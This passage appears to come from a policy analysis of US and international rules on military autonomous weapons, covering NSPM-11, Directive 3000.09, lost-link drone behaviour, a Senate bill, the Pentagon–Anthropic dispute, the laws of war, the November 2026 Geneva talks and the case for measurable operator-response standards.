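President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), with a 90-day deadline of September 3. No revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026, although the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that outsiders can examine.

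Under the memorandum, the revised directive should respect the chain of command and fit a general policy that military AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum does not mention operator input or lost links, but robustness and controllability can conflict when a link fails. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and robustness as the ability to keep performing in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A drone that finishes its attack despite jamming is robust, but its operator can neither monitor nor correct it. Aborting the attack may be safer, but it lets an enemy stop the drone with a jammer. The revised directive will have to favor one of these two goals or specify when each comes first.

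The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security, due for White House review within 120 days. Those methods could include a lost-link test, but the memorandum does not require one.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress fear the revision will weaken safety procedures and human input. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking what the Pentagon was considering. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried about an update because he expects the military to want reliable weapons.

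The directive also leaves out much of the software that shapes human decisions. NOTUS describes a US strike that mistakenly hit a girls' school in Iran labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report does not establish that AI chose the school, but the case shows that a weapon can hit exactly the target an operator approved when the approval was based on wrong information. A rule about what the weapon does after launch would not have prevented this.

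The Pentagon is reorganizing the forces that will use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for a new four-star command for drones and robots, which should start work by October 1, 2027. A November 30 memo called for instructions to the services on robotics career fields by December 4. Those instructions could affect human judgment as much as the directive does, because they affect who becomes an operator and how much practice each one gets. The command's stated mission emphasizes building unmanned systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, which will tend to raise the number of vehicles per operator unless staffing also grows.

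Written policy also has limited value if programs do not follow it. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Officials said that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Directive 3000.09 is separate from those guidelines, but it requires weapons with AI to be consistent with the department's responsible AI principles.

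### The Senate bill and the dispute with Anthropic

Congress could put some of the requirements into law, so that the Pentagon could not change them by itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate committee text for the fiscal 2027 defense bill includes provisions on autonomous weapons that cover supervision, ending engagements, fail-safes and a repository of incidents. According to NOTUS, the bill would also write some of the directive's testing procedures into law and require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. As of June 2026, the bill had not reached the Senate floor, and its text could still change.

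One provision would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment." This would extend the standard from weapons to planning software, including software that helps prepare the target lists operators rely on. But NOTUS notes that the bill does not spell out what the judgment would look like, so a court or inspector would still have to interpret an undefined phrase, even though it would now be in a statute.

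The repository could fill a gap in the evidence if it records more than accidents. To calculate a failure rate, investigators would also need to know how many lost links, vetoes and refused proposals ended well. Accident reports and the Patriot inquiries leave out those numbers.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the question of whether a supplier can impose stricter limits than the government does. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Directive 3000.09 does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Puresource News reports that the administration cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts and called the company a supply chain risk.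 Anthropic responded with two lawsuits. The administration still granted the National Security Agency a waiver to use one of Anthropic's models.

NSPM-11 takes the government's side of this argument. It calls for contracts or other means to keep any company from blocking or disabling an AI system that US forces depend on. A practical reason for this is that a supplier that could switch off a weapon's software in combat would be another cause of lost control. But a supplier's refusal can be a safeguard when the supplier knows the weaknesses of its software better than the buyer does. Without that safeguard, more depends on the Pentagon's own testing.

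### The laws of war and allied policies

The laws of war impose duties that continue after an attack has begun, though they do not require a person to approve every shot. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take feasible precautions. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

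A lost link makes this duty harder to apply. An operator who sees a bus drive onto the bridge must call off the attack if the harm would be excessive, but cannot see the bus if the return link has failed. The better argument is that a commander who expects jamming has to take it into account beforehand, when precautions are still feasible. The commander could choose a shorter flight, a target away from traffic, or a drone that aborts, though the protocol does not specify which of these is enough. One could also argue, less convincingly, that the attack may proceed after the link fails because no danger has become apparent.

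Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the weapon in real time or set limits on it beforehand. When a drone loses its link, only the preset limits remain. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, assigns responsibility for assessing and accepting the risks of such systems. It regulates how officials reach a decision about a system but leaves response-time and staffing figures to individual programs.

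NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. Its governability principle calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's AI principles use nearly the same language. Neither covers the most difficult lost-link case, in which a drone continues its attack as programmed even if its operator would now want to stop it. The drone is behaving as intended, and an order to deactivate it would not arrive.

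In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain. The rules would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and scale, and keep them away from places where civilians are present. They would also require human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation." An autonomous weapon that its operators cannot contact would have trouble meeting this condition, even if its use were limited in time and area. But the ICRC does not specify how quickly operators must be able to intervene, and its definition of an autonomous weapon does not cover a drone that only finishes an attack on a target a person chose.

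### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Drafts by its expert group have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control." Adding "control" to the American term "judgment" suggests that a person should still be able to influence the weapon after making the first decision. "Context-appropriate" weakens that demand, since a government can argue that a time limit set before launch is enough control in some contexts. The phrase does not settle what a weapon may do when its link fails.

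The treaty's members broadly divide into three camps, and most members want binding rules. Before the conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed immediate negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. The vote is a sign of broad political support, but it does not commit those countries to a treaty.

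Russia and the United States have resisted new binding rules, arguing that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons. The US government also expects AI to make attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians, a claim that NSPM-11 repeats. On this view, a treaty written now could ban weapons that would be safer than the ones they replace.

China has taken a position between the two, supporting a ban only on weapons with a narrow set of features. One of these is that nobody can end the weapon's operation once it starts. A drone whose operator picked the target would fall outside China's definition even if a lost link meant nobody could stop it, because the definition also requires full autonomy throughout the task.

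The November conference ended early on Saturday the 21st without negotiations on a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. Supporters first proposed negotiating a protocol, the usual form of binding agreement under the existing treaty, and then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m. the prohibitions were gone, and states would only "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument." Løvold works for Lex International, which favors a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

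States have until 2028 to produce this instrument, and any of them can block it. They have not decided whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called the result a significant achievement while acknowledging that others would view it less favorably. Campaigners called it a delay. Løvold argues that governments serious about the issue will have to negotiate outside the convention. A treaty made that way would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

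### Flexible or measurable standards

The table shows how little these texts require in numbers.

| Text | Response time | Default action | Vehicles per operator | Lost-link test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | None | End the engagement if it cannot stay within limits and gets no input | None | Realistic tests with enemy countermeasures, but no specific lost-link test |
| NSPM-11 | None | None | None | Orders common test methods without naming lost links |
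| Senate committee text | None in NOTUS's account | Deals with fail-safes and ending engagements | None in NOTUS's account | Would put some of the directive's testing rules into law |
| UK policy and JSP 936 | None | None for all systems | None | Left to each program |
| NATO principles | None | Ability to disengage or deactivate | None | None |
| ICRC recommendations | "Timely", without a number | Ability to deactivate | None | None |
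| Geneva decision, November 2026 | None | None | None | None |

Those who favor flexible standards can point out that one number would not suit every weapon. A ten-second wait is too long when a missile is about to hit a ship and needlessly short when the target is a parked truck. Technology also changes faster than rules. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be outdated six months after it is adopted, and Horowitz said the drafters of the current directive wanted it to adapt to new technology. Published limits could also help an enemy. If every drone aborts after 30 seconds without a link, an enemy who knows the limit can make drones abort by jamming their links for slightly longer.

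Limits can also encourage the wrong behavior. A crew that must answer within ten seconds can comply by approving every request, and hurried operators already tend to rely on the machine. A limit on vehicles per operator would not have prevented the Uruzgan strike.

The argument for measurable standards is that a numerical pass mark would let testers reject a weapon before it reaches a battlefield. Without one, "appropriate levels of human judgment" could become as empty a phrase as the "positive human control" of air-defense crews, because after an accident program officials can nearly always argue that their level was appropriate.

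A rule that fixes the required performance and lets the rest vary can avoid some of the problems of a universal number. Suppose operators must answer at least 95% of a drone fleet's queries within the decision window. The table applies the earlier queueing model, with an average of 15 seconds of work per query. Each vehicle sends one query every four minutes in quiet conditions and one every minute during an attack.

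| Decision window (seconds) | Vehicles per operator, quiet | Vehicles per operator, during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | 1 |
| 80 | 7 | 1 |
| 120 | 10 | 2 |

An army that staffed for quiet conditions with an 80-second window would assign seven vehicles to each operator and break the rule in the first ambush. With a 40-second window, even one vehicle is too many, because about 7% of answers would take too long even without a queue. The designers would have to simplify the decision, lengthen the window or accept the default action more often. They would find this problem during development if they applied the rule, but would miss it if they used a fixed ratio of four vehicles per operator.

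A measurable standard would also need a test of judgment, because speed doesn't measure the quality of the operators' answers. Testers could plant wrong targets among the machine's proposals and count how many the operators approve. They could do this with the full number of vehicles, in the middle of a long shift, and with the link failing at random moments.

The Pentagon's directive already allows for such figures. It assigns the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, a task the 2012 text did not mention. Each program could have its own thresholds, which would answer the objection that weapons differ. Keeping the values secret would keep an enemy from learning exactly when a drone will take its default action. The public standard would then require only that the figures exist and that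 independent testers check them, but outsiders would have to trust the testers.
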